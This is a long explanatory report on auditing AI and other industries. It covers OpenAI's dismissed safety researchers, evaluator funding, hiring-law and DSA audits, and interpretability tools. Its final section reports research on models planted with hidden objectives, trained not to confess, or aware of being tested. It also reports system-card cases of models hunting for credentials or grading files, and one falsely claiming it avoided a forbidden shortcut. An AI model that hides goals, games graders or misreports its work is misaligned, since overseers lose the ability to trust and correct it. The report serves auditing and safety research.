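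Balesni similarly said that OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also said in an open letter that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives on their outside contacts, and that Wang had told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email.

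OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, says the breach went beyond what the letter described and denies that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI did not describe the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

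The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has published no findings from its investigation, and the three people who lost their jobs have their own interest in how the story is told. Both accounts could be partly true, because Korbak's job may have been to talk to METR and he may still have told METR something he wasn't allowed to share. Companies need rules about what employees can share with evaluators, and AI developers worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival.

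Even a justified dismissal can make an audit worse. Auditors depend on employees to tell them where to look. Balesni said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and feared searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC (2026). An employee who does not know why Korbak was fired has good reason to say as little as possible to METR. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell an assessor, even if it never discusses the three cases.

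The three researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull away from METR. Instead, OpenAI signed an agreement with METR within six weeks. But all three consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise.

### Who pays the evaluators?

An auditor who depends on a client for money has a reason not to upset that client. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, expressed this worry to CNBC as a question any auditor might ask before publishing an unfavorable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

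Some auditors respond by refusing payment from their clients. METR takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, and Transluce is taking none for its OpenAI pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Refusing payment has become easier because donors are giving more. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024.

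OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and says that payment never depends on the result. This rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but the company still decides whom to invite next time. Refusing payment also has a limited effect, because even a nonprofit with plenty of donations can't evaluate an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

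The evaluators are also much smaller than the companies they examine. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and in autumn 2026 it was working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". The difference between METR's two agreements supports his claim. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it had agreed to something narrower. If METR's bargaining skill or principles had determined the terms, they would probably have been similar at both companies.

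Goodfire will help OpenAI debug its training runs, which is useful but closer to consulting than to auditing. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects more generally that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) The objection is fair for staff interviews and extra access, where OpenAI decides, but weaker for METR's study of the training run, within which METR sets its own priorities.

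### When an audit becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a more radical criticism in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its controls, meaning its policies, records and sign-offs. Organisations learn what auditors look for and produce more of it. Such audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", comfort outsiders whether or not the underlying work has improved. Since hardly anyone measures what audits achieve, a scandal usually leads to demands for more of them.

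Some of the 2026 arrangements are open to this criticism. Transluce will mainly assess OpenAI's tests, so a good result would be evidence that the tests are good, and only indirectly that the models are. Checking the tests is still worthwhile because OpenAI relies on them, and a blind spot in them could affect many models. Transluce can also run some tests of its own, so it can compare OpenAI's paperwork with what the models do.

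The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of approvals that rest on a company's own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft but lets some of the manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US transport department's inspector general. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

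In 2020, investigators for the House of Representatives' transport committee reported that Boeing had known since 2012 of a simulator session in which a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed a response within four seconds, and the investigators found no sign that Boeing had given the FAA this result. They also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

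These checkers were on Boeing's payroll, so the case is better evidence about self-assessment than about groups like METR. It is still relevant to METR, because the FAA had the legal power to demand almost anything and yet didn't learn a fact that Boeing's engineers knew. Defenders of delegation can reply that the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself, and that American commercial flying became very safe over decades of heavy delegation. One disaster can't settle whether delegation does more harm than good. In 2020 Congress kept the practice but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the checking, and banned manufacturers from interfering with them.

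### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat comes much closer to measuring the effect of payment. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. State rules required certain industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

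The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate they had been.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every plant the auditors failed was over the limit, they passed 52 of every 59 plants that were, so the false-pass rate was at least 88%. Their approval was worth almost nothing, because a plant with a pass had at most a 44% chance of being within the limit, compared with 41% for a plant picked at random.

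Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. This is a strong answer to Power because the researchers measured the pollution as well as the paperwork and found improvements in both.

The result supports pooled funding, in which companies pay into a common fund and someone else picks the auditor. Anthropic says money for evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. The experiment changed several things at once, though, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the pool and how much from random assignment, repeat measurements or bonuses for accuracy. A pool that still let each company pick a friendly auditor might achieve little.

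AI would also be harder to audit this way. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions with an instrument, but two competent teams may disagree about whether a model is deceptive. Random assignment also needs interchangeable auditors, and few organisations can do what METR does. Repeat checks look easier to adopt. A second team could re-examine a sample of finished AI audits, which would give a first estimate of how often auditors miss faults.

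### Licensed auditors and public ones

Another reply to the critics is to accredit auditors. Fathom, an American policy nonprofit, wants governments to license private verification organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators might "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep AI companies' business. California has gone part of the way with a state register of AI auditors. Licensing can keep out incompetent auditors, and the threat of losing a licence may keep some honest. But Gujarat's auditors already needed certification from the regulator, and they still passed most of the offenders. A licensing body would need to check auditors' results as well as their qualifications.

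Governments could do the auditing instead. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in industries including aviation, finance and medical software. They found that public bodies were more involved where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. The most capable AI models fit that description. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Under public supervision, private firms could handle governance audits, security audits and tests that only send queries to a model.

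The paper's nine cases describe who audits each industry, but the paper does not measure whether the audits work. It classes aviation as an industry with heavy public involvement at every step, from designing the checks to judging the evidence, yet the FAA still depended on Boeing's employees to check much of the 737 MAX. Public auditors are useful only if they have enough skilled staff to do the work themselves. Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of such staff. They suggest funding them with a mix of public money and industry fees, so AI companies would pay part of the cost without choosing who examines them.

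## What happens when a law requires audits?

Governments can also require companies to hire private auditors. New York City was the first to do this for commercial algorithms. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Researchers have since counted the audits that employers published, and state auditors have checked the city's enforcement.

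### What New York requires

An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor can't have helped build or distribute the tool and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor, according to Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring*. Violations can cost up to $1,500 each per day.

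According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a hiring tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule human judgment or other evidence. A software score that counts for 40% of a decision is therefore covered if an interview and a written test count for 30% each, but not if an interview counts for the other 60%. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

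The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 100 men and 60 women. The selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/50, or 0.6. American federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though not as proof. In this example, the tool would have to advance 80 women to reach 0.8.

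New York makes employers publish the ratio but sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 can post it online and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, they found 14 audits and 12 notices.

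The sample consisted largely of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants. The researchers also added 14 employers whose audits they had already found in a pilot study. A random draw of 391 names from the full list of 511 would include about 11 of these on average. The share of employers with a published audit is therefore probably lower across the city than the 5% in the sample.

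The evidence does not show that the other 95% broke the law. An employer without a published audit might not use hiring software, might use it but have decided that the law does not apply, or might never have heard of the law. Some employers were probably still looking for an auditor, and others had posted the audit where the students did not find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if the law covered only 20 of the 391 employers, but 9% if it covered 200.

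The researchers also wrote to employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One firm said it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York to comply. That may have been good for applicants if the tools were biased, but it looks the same as evasion in a count of published audits.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result, because a ratio of 0.6 could help someone sue them. The fine for not publishing is at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. Auditors interviewed for Groves and colleagues' *Auditing Work* (2024) said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. They also thought that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below 0.8. These are the impressions of people who sell audits, but the published results are also consistent with employers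 withholding low ratios. Only nine of the 386 published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8.

### What the published audits leave out

A larger collection of audits shows worse results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024, and 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8.

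The two results are closer than they look because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Wright and colleagues had 13 distinct reports with about 30 ratios each. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all reports with 30 ratios would contain at least one that did. A vendor who said that nearly every ratio met the 0.8 threshold and a critic who said that half the reports contained one below it could therefore both be telling the truth.

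Some low ratios are also due to chance. Suppose a fair tool gives every applicant a 50% chance of being selected, and the most-selected group has a rate of exactly 50%. A group of 20 applicants would get a ratio below 0.8 about 13% of the time, compared with about 0.2% for a group of 200. New York lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data, which avoids some false alarms. But this rule mostly removes Native American and Pacific Islander applicants, so the audits contain the least information about some of the groups the law should protect.

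Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50% of the most-selected group and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be Black. The ratio of the two rates is 0.9. Now suppose another 50 applicants did not state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool selected them all, the true rate for Black applicants would be 95/150, or about 63%, and the ratio would be about 1.27. If it rejected them all, the rate would be 45/150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%. The second assumption is more realistic, but the true ratios are still very uncertain.

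Other audits tested something different from what the employer does. For tools that give scores, the rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, the ratio is 1, meaning the groups have equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 people, and 15 of them are men, women are a third as likely as men to get an interview. Employers can also rely on data pooled from other companies, so an audit may include few or none of their own applicants. At least one auditor used scores from a random number generator, which can't show how a tool treats real people.

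Yet some companies described these audits as if they proved that their tools were unbiased. One vendor claimed that its audit ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases". One auditor passed tools on various standards, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

### One problem or 17?

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. This approach works better for restaurant overcharging than for hiring software, because job applicants seldom know whether a program rejected them, let alone how much weight the employer gave its output.

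In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The department had received very few complaints (National Law Review, *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions*, 2026), perhaps partly because some got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% never reached the department. The helpline told one caller to take the complaint to the employer (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

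DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their methods and where employers had posted the results. Nobody has established that all 17 broke the law, but if they did, DCWP missed at least 16. The 32 names came from researchers' lists of companies with published audits, so the review doesn't show what DCWP would have found among employers that had not published one.

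Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

DCWP replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to handle complaints better and review audits more closely. But it would not commit to looking for violations that no one had complained about, or to fully investigating the ones the Comptroller had flagged. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.) According to City & State (2026), state auditors have found a similar weakness in the city's own use of AI, where agencies report their own tools and some risk assessments are voluntary.

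The department has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has brought an aggressive style of enforcement from the Federal Trade Commission. The mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. WilmerHale also notes that the city announced a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash in September. The settlement shows that the department can enforce a law vigorously, but it concerned delivery workers' pay and is not evidence that the department has done the same with Local Law 144.

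### Europe's list of platforms

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission names the very large online platforms and search engines that must hire an independent auditor at least once a year, so companies can't decide for themselves whether the law covers them. All 19 that were due to report in the first round published their audits at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). When the second round appeared a year later, anyone could see that reports from Temu and XNXX.com were missing, because the Commission had named the companies that had to report.

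Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that in the first round auditors reached negative conclusions about every platform except Wikipedia. Audit opinions hardly improved in the second round, when 19 of the 23 platforms received negative opinions and only one, Stripchat, received a fully positive one.

KPMG (2026), itself an auditing firm, found more progress. It counted a fall in negative opinions from 11% to 6% between the two rounds, and a rise in positive ones from 72% to 79%. The results probably differ because auditors give a separate opinion on each duty, and a platform can fix several faults but still get a negative overall result because of one that remains. A Commission official told MLex that the first round was largely a success and that many companies were already correcting themselves. That may be true, but four platforms were new in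 the second round, and auditors may have become easier to satisfy. Nobody independently repeated the audits the way the researchers in Gujarat repeated pollution measurements.

The audits were weakest on the DSA's hardest requirement, that platforms assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or to children. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors had mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the rules. Only X, formerly Twitter, received negative opinions on these duties. For four companies that the Commission was already investigating, the auditors declined to give an opinion. They may have had good legal reasons, but as a result the public learned least from the audits where the regulator already suspected a problem.

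### The duties now arriving

Most newer hiring laws have not copied New York's audit requirement. Connecticut based its rules partly on laws like Local Law 144 but requires written notice instead of a bias audit. Illinois also requires notice and, unlike New York, makes it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions. National Law Review's *US Employers Face Evolving State Obligations for Human Resources AI / ADMT Use* lists several other state laws, including California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026.

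| Law | Main duties | Date they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois HB 3773 | No AI with discriminatory effects in employment decisions; notice that an employer uses AI | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most capable models publish safety plans and report serious incidents | January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 947 (No Robo Bosses Act) | Human involvement in dismissals and discipline | July 1, 2027 |
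| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Written notice to applicants and employees | October 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logging, transparency, human oversight and robustness | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products |

The EU AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. Article 12 requires a system to log events automatically, which gives a later auditor records to examine. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output, and Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system and intervene. Article 15 covers accuracy, security and robustness, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness. For hiring tools, the maker checks compliance itself, without an outside auditor. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of changes that took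 effect in July.

California has taken two other approaches. AB 1405, which concerns the state register of auditors, regulates auditors but does not require anyone to be audited. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, offered developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified their models. This would have reversed the incentive under New York's law, which can make an honest audit legally risky, but it could also have led developers to look for the most lenient certifier.

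Federal law may override some state laws. A White House framework from March 2026 recommends a single national standard, and a draft bill from June would stop states from regulating AI model development for three years, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). Neither document is binding. The framework would let states keep their consumer protection powers, so laws aimed at developers, such as the RAISE Act, seem more likely to be overridden than hiring laws.

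In the meantime, the White House has relied on a voluntary accord that no court can enforce. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press reported it as an agreement to "self-police".

### Do mandates work better than voluntary audits?

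The best argument for making audits compulsory is that a company with something to hide will not volunteer for one. But nobody can show that New York's law reached such companies. All three companies covered by the *Gender Shades* audit improved their products, though no law required the audit. In Gujarat, where audits were required, the auditors passed most of the offenders. These cases differ too much to show whether mandatory or voluntary audits work better, but they do show that a legal requirement alone does not make an audit work.

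The clearest lesson is that it matters who decides whether the law applies. Europe lists the platforms that must be audited and gets an audit from almost all of them, while New York leaves employers to decide whether they are covered and can't say how many audits it should have received. Listing 19 platforms is much easier than listing every employer that uses hiring software, but New York could get some of the same benefit by requiring all large employers to declare whether they use such software and how much weight they give it. The city could then check the declarations and punish false ones.

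The evidence is also fairly strong that a regulator that reviews audits only superficially will miss a lot. The Comptroller's staff found many more potential violations than DCWP did in the same 32 companies. The Gujarat experiment also supports this, though repeat measurements were one of several changes in it.

Publishing results seems to help when outsiders choose the companies and name them, as in *Gender Shades*. It helps less when a company can withhold its audit or hide it at the bottom of a website. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file audits with the regulator, which would post them all in one place and keep the old ones. That would make the audits easy to find, but employers would still fear being sued over a bad ratio.

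It is harder to say whether a law needs a penalty for failing the audit, because New York has never set a passing score. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* now requires a study of how these tools affect employees. A minimum ratio of 0.8 would give employers a reason to replace a biased tool, but also a reason to choose data that puts the ratio just above 0.8, which the current rules on pooling and missing applicants would make easy.

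## Can interpretability tools find faults before release?

New York's auditors can calculate an impact ratio without knowing how a hiring tool works, and that is enough for a tool that gives each applicant a score. But tests can cover only a tiny share of the answers a chatbot can give, so developers have begun to look for faults inside the model as well. Anthropic now describes this work in its system cards, the documents in which developers report a released model's tests and risks. Researchers have also planted faults in models and counted how often auditors find them, which gives a known right answer that most audits lack.

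### What goes on inside a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of thousands of numbers. The list passes through dozens of layers, each of which changes it a little using the lists for earlier tokens and the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. After the last layer, the model calculates which token is likely to come next. The lists in between are called activations, and they are different for every text.

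Activations can hold information that never appears in the answer, such as a user's likely occupation. Amodei (2025) explains in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that models represent far more concepts than they have neurons, so a concept such as "nurse" is spread over many numbers in the activations, each of which also helps represent other concepts. This arrangement emerges during training rather than by design, so researchers have to work out afterwards what the numbers mean.

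Interpretability tools can easily mislead the researchers who use them. An older tool, the saliency map, is meant to highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier, and in a photograph of a bird it would often highlight the bird. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, which erased what the model had learned, and drew the maps again. Some methods produced different maps, as they should have, but others produced nearly the same map as before. Those maps were mostly tracing edges in the photograph and could not have explained the model's decision. Newer tools also need tests that could show they don't work.

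### Probes, autoencoders, tracing and steering

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher collects prompts labelled harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations. The probe multiplies each number in an activation **h** by its own weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, which gives the score **w**·**h** + *b*. Training finds the weights **w** and the constant *b* that best separate the two groups. The score measures one property, which the researcher has to choose in advance.

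A probe can go wrong by learning a feature that merely accompanies the label. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. They removed these differences, trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others, including harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises and harmless requests that looked harmful. The probes were still nearly perfect, whereas probes that had learned only superficial cues would probably have failed. Even a successful probe shows only that the information is present in the model, not that the model uses it.

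A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes in a huge number of activations and learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from which it can rebuild each activation:

**h** ≈ *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + *f*₃**d**₃ + …

Each **d** is a feature and each *f* is its strength. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero, so only a few features are active at once. Researchers name a feature by reading the passages in which it is strongest. Anthropic found one feature that represents music genres that express discontent. An autoencoder could help an auditor by turning up a concept that nobody thought to look for.

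Researchers usually check a sparse autoencoder by measuring how closely its features rebuild the original activation, but a good reconstruction does not prove that the model uses those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data with known features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The method may work better on real models, but it is hard to tell because no one has a list of a real model's true features.

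Tracing follows the steps a model takes from one prompt to one answer. It produces a diagram, called an attribution graph, that estimates how strongly each feature influenced later ones. Amodei gives the example of asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" triggers "Austin". A researcher can check the diagram by suppressing the "Texas" feature. If the model still answers "Austin" just as readily, something is missing from the diagram.

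In steering, a researcher chooses a direction, scales it to a chosen strength, adds it to the model's activations while the model is running, and watches what the model does. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering can also test what the other tools suggest. If a feature is labelled correctly, steering with it should change behaviour in the expected way, and by more than a random direction of the same strength would.

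A feature's label doesn't always show what amplifying the feature will do. Anthropic studied an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview that had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model search less, because it refused to continue more often. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky act and a negative judgement of it. An engineer who trusted the label and turned the feature down would also have reduced the searching, but would have misunderstood why.

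*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that turns activations into sentences. The researchers train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. They score each description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anyone can read the descriptions, but they often contain invented details. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket from a text that never mentioned one. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur over several tokens and check them with other tools. When the descriptions suggested that a model was planning to end a couplet with "rabbit", they rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted it back into activations and steered the model with the difference,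 which changed the rhyme about half the time.

### Four teams and one hidden motive

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the closest thing to a real audit with these tools. Researchers at Anthropic gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model.

They planted the motive in two stages. First they trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. According to the study, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Then the researchers trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover that the model was aiming for high scores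 from reward models at the user's expense, not just notice a symptom such as the chocolate.

Three teams had the model's weights and its training data, and all three found the motive. The fourth could only send queries and did not find it. These results seem to support giving auditors deeper access, but they don't show whether the weights or the data helped more, because the three successful teams had both and only four teams took part. The training data contained the invented study, so a team could find it by searching the data without looking at the model's activations.

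Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they already know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced them with AI agents that could start afresh each time. A single agent found the motive in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Success depended largely on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data.

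However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder whose own training data included the invented documents, and failed with one whose data did not. The autoencoder may have worked mainly as an indirect way of searching for those documents. Such a search would help much less in a real audit, where there may be no document that reveals the fault.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) repeated the game with both kinds of autoencoder trained only on general text. AI auditors with the tool that writes descriptions found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data. Without the tool, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders picked up single quirks, such as the chocolate, but not the motive that connected them. The description tool was a big relative improvement,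 but at least 85% of the audits that used it still missed a serious fault that someone had planted.

### Fifty-six models with planted faults

A test with only one hidden motive is narrow. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 kinds of fault in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The faults include quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, giving in to users who are wrong, and making up citations. The researchers used two ways of planting each fault and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave four versions of each fault and 56 models in total.

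An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Investigations that found the fault |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| A helper that makes the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
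| A helper that supplies many different openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods all work from text alone. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders produced a large gain on one model, which had a hidden bias against AI regulation. They raised the agent's score from 1 in 16 investigations to 8 in 16, but two of the text methods scored 15 in 16.

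Some of the trouble came from how the agent used the tools. Steering towards honesty made models report faults they did not have, and the agent investigated them. In another case, the planted fault was a habit of cheating on programming tests. The autoencoder gave a good clue by identifying features about the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also expect further work on the tools to improve the results.

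These success rates let us estimate how often a system that passes an audit is sound. Take the earlier example of 1,000 systems, of which 700 are sound, and suppose that the auditor never raises a false alarm. With the best method in the table, 126 of the 300 unsound systems would pass, and an approved system would be sound about 85% of the time. With chat alone, the figure would be 78%. On the hardest group of models, where the agent found the fault in only 22.2% of investigations on average, it would be 75%, barely above the 70% for a system that nobody has examined. Even these estimates are optimistic, because a real auditor who makes ten guesses has no answer key to show which one is right. AuditBench also contains no sound models, so it can't measure false alarms.

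### What Anthropic found in its own models

Much of the section on the model's internals in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) is about whether the model can tell when it is being tested. Good behaviour in a test is less reassuring if the model has recognised the test. Anthropic used probes to look for internal signs of this recognition, and suppressed those signs to see how the model then behaved.

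The 2026 work with written descriptions suggests that models often recognize when they are being tested. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 16% of cases, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in ordinary use.

Nobody can directly observe whether a model takes something for a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure by changing things that should affect it. For example, they reworded a chemistry exam question as a casual message from someone in a laboratory. Across 11 sets of tests, more realistic wording lowered the signs of test awareness or left them unchanged. The percentages are rough, however. On one test that gave the model a chance to blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than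 the model openly expressed in its written reasoning. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer and probably missed the relevant passages.

In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with interpretability methods as practical tools for assessing the model's alignment. These included sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs and the tool that describes activations in words.

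In one case from that assessment, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the activations showed that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

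In another case, the model had to use a calculator that the testers had rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An attribution graph indicated that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and gave more weight to its own result, so the omission may not have been deliberate concealment.

In April 2026, Anthropic monitored activations during training on a large scale for the first time, with Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers listed features related to deception, cheating and other concerns, and flagged any transcript in which the strength of one of these features was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one, the model searched the computer for files that would show how its task would be graded. In another, it had no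 tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a feature linked to guilt was active.

Nobody planted these faults, which makes them valuable evidence, but interpretability contributed more to some of the findings than to others. Engineers had already seen the Russian answers, so the tool explained that fault but did not discover it. The search for grading files was visible in the model's commands, so a monitor that read only the text might have caught it. The best evidence for interpretability is a Mythos Preview transcript in which the model used a forbidden programming shortcut and added a line claiming that it had not. The descriptions pointed to reasoning about how to mislead a grader, none of which appeared in what the model wrote.

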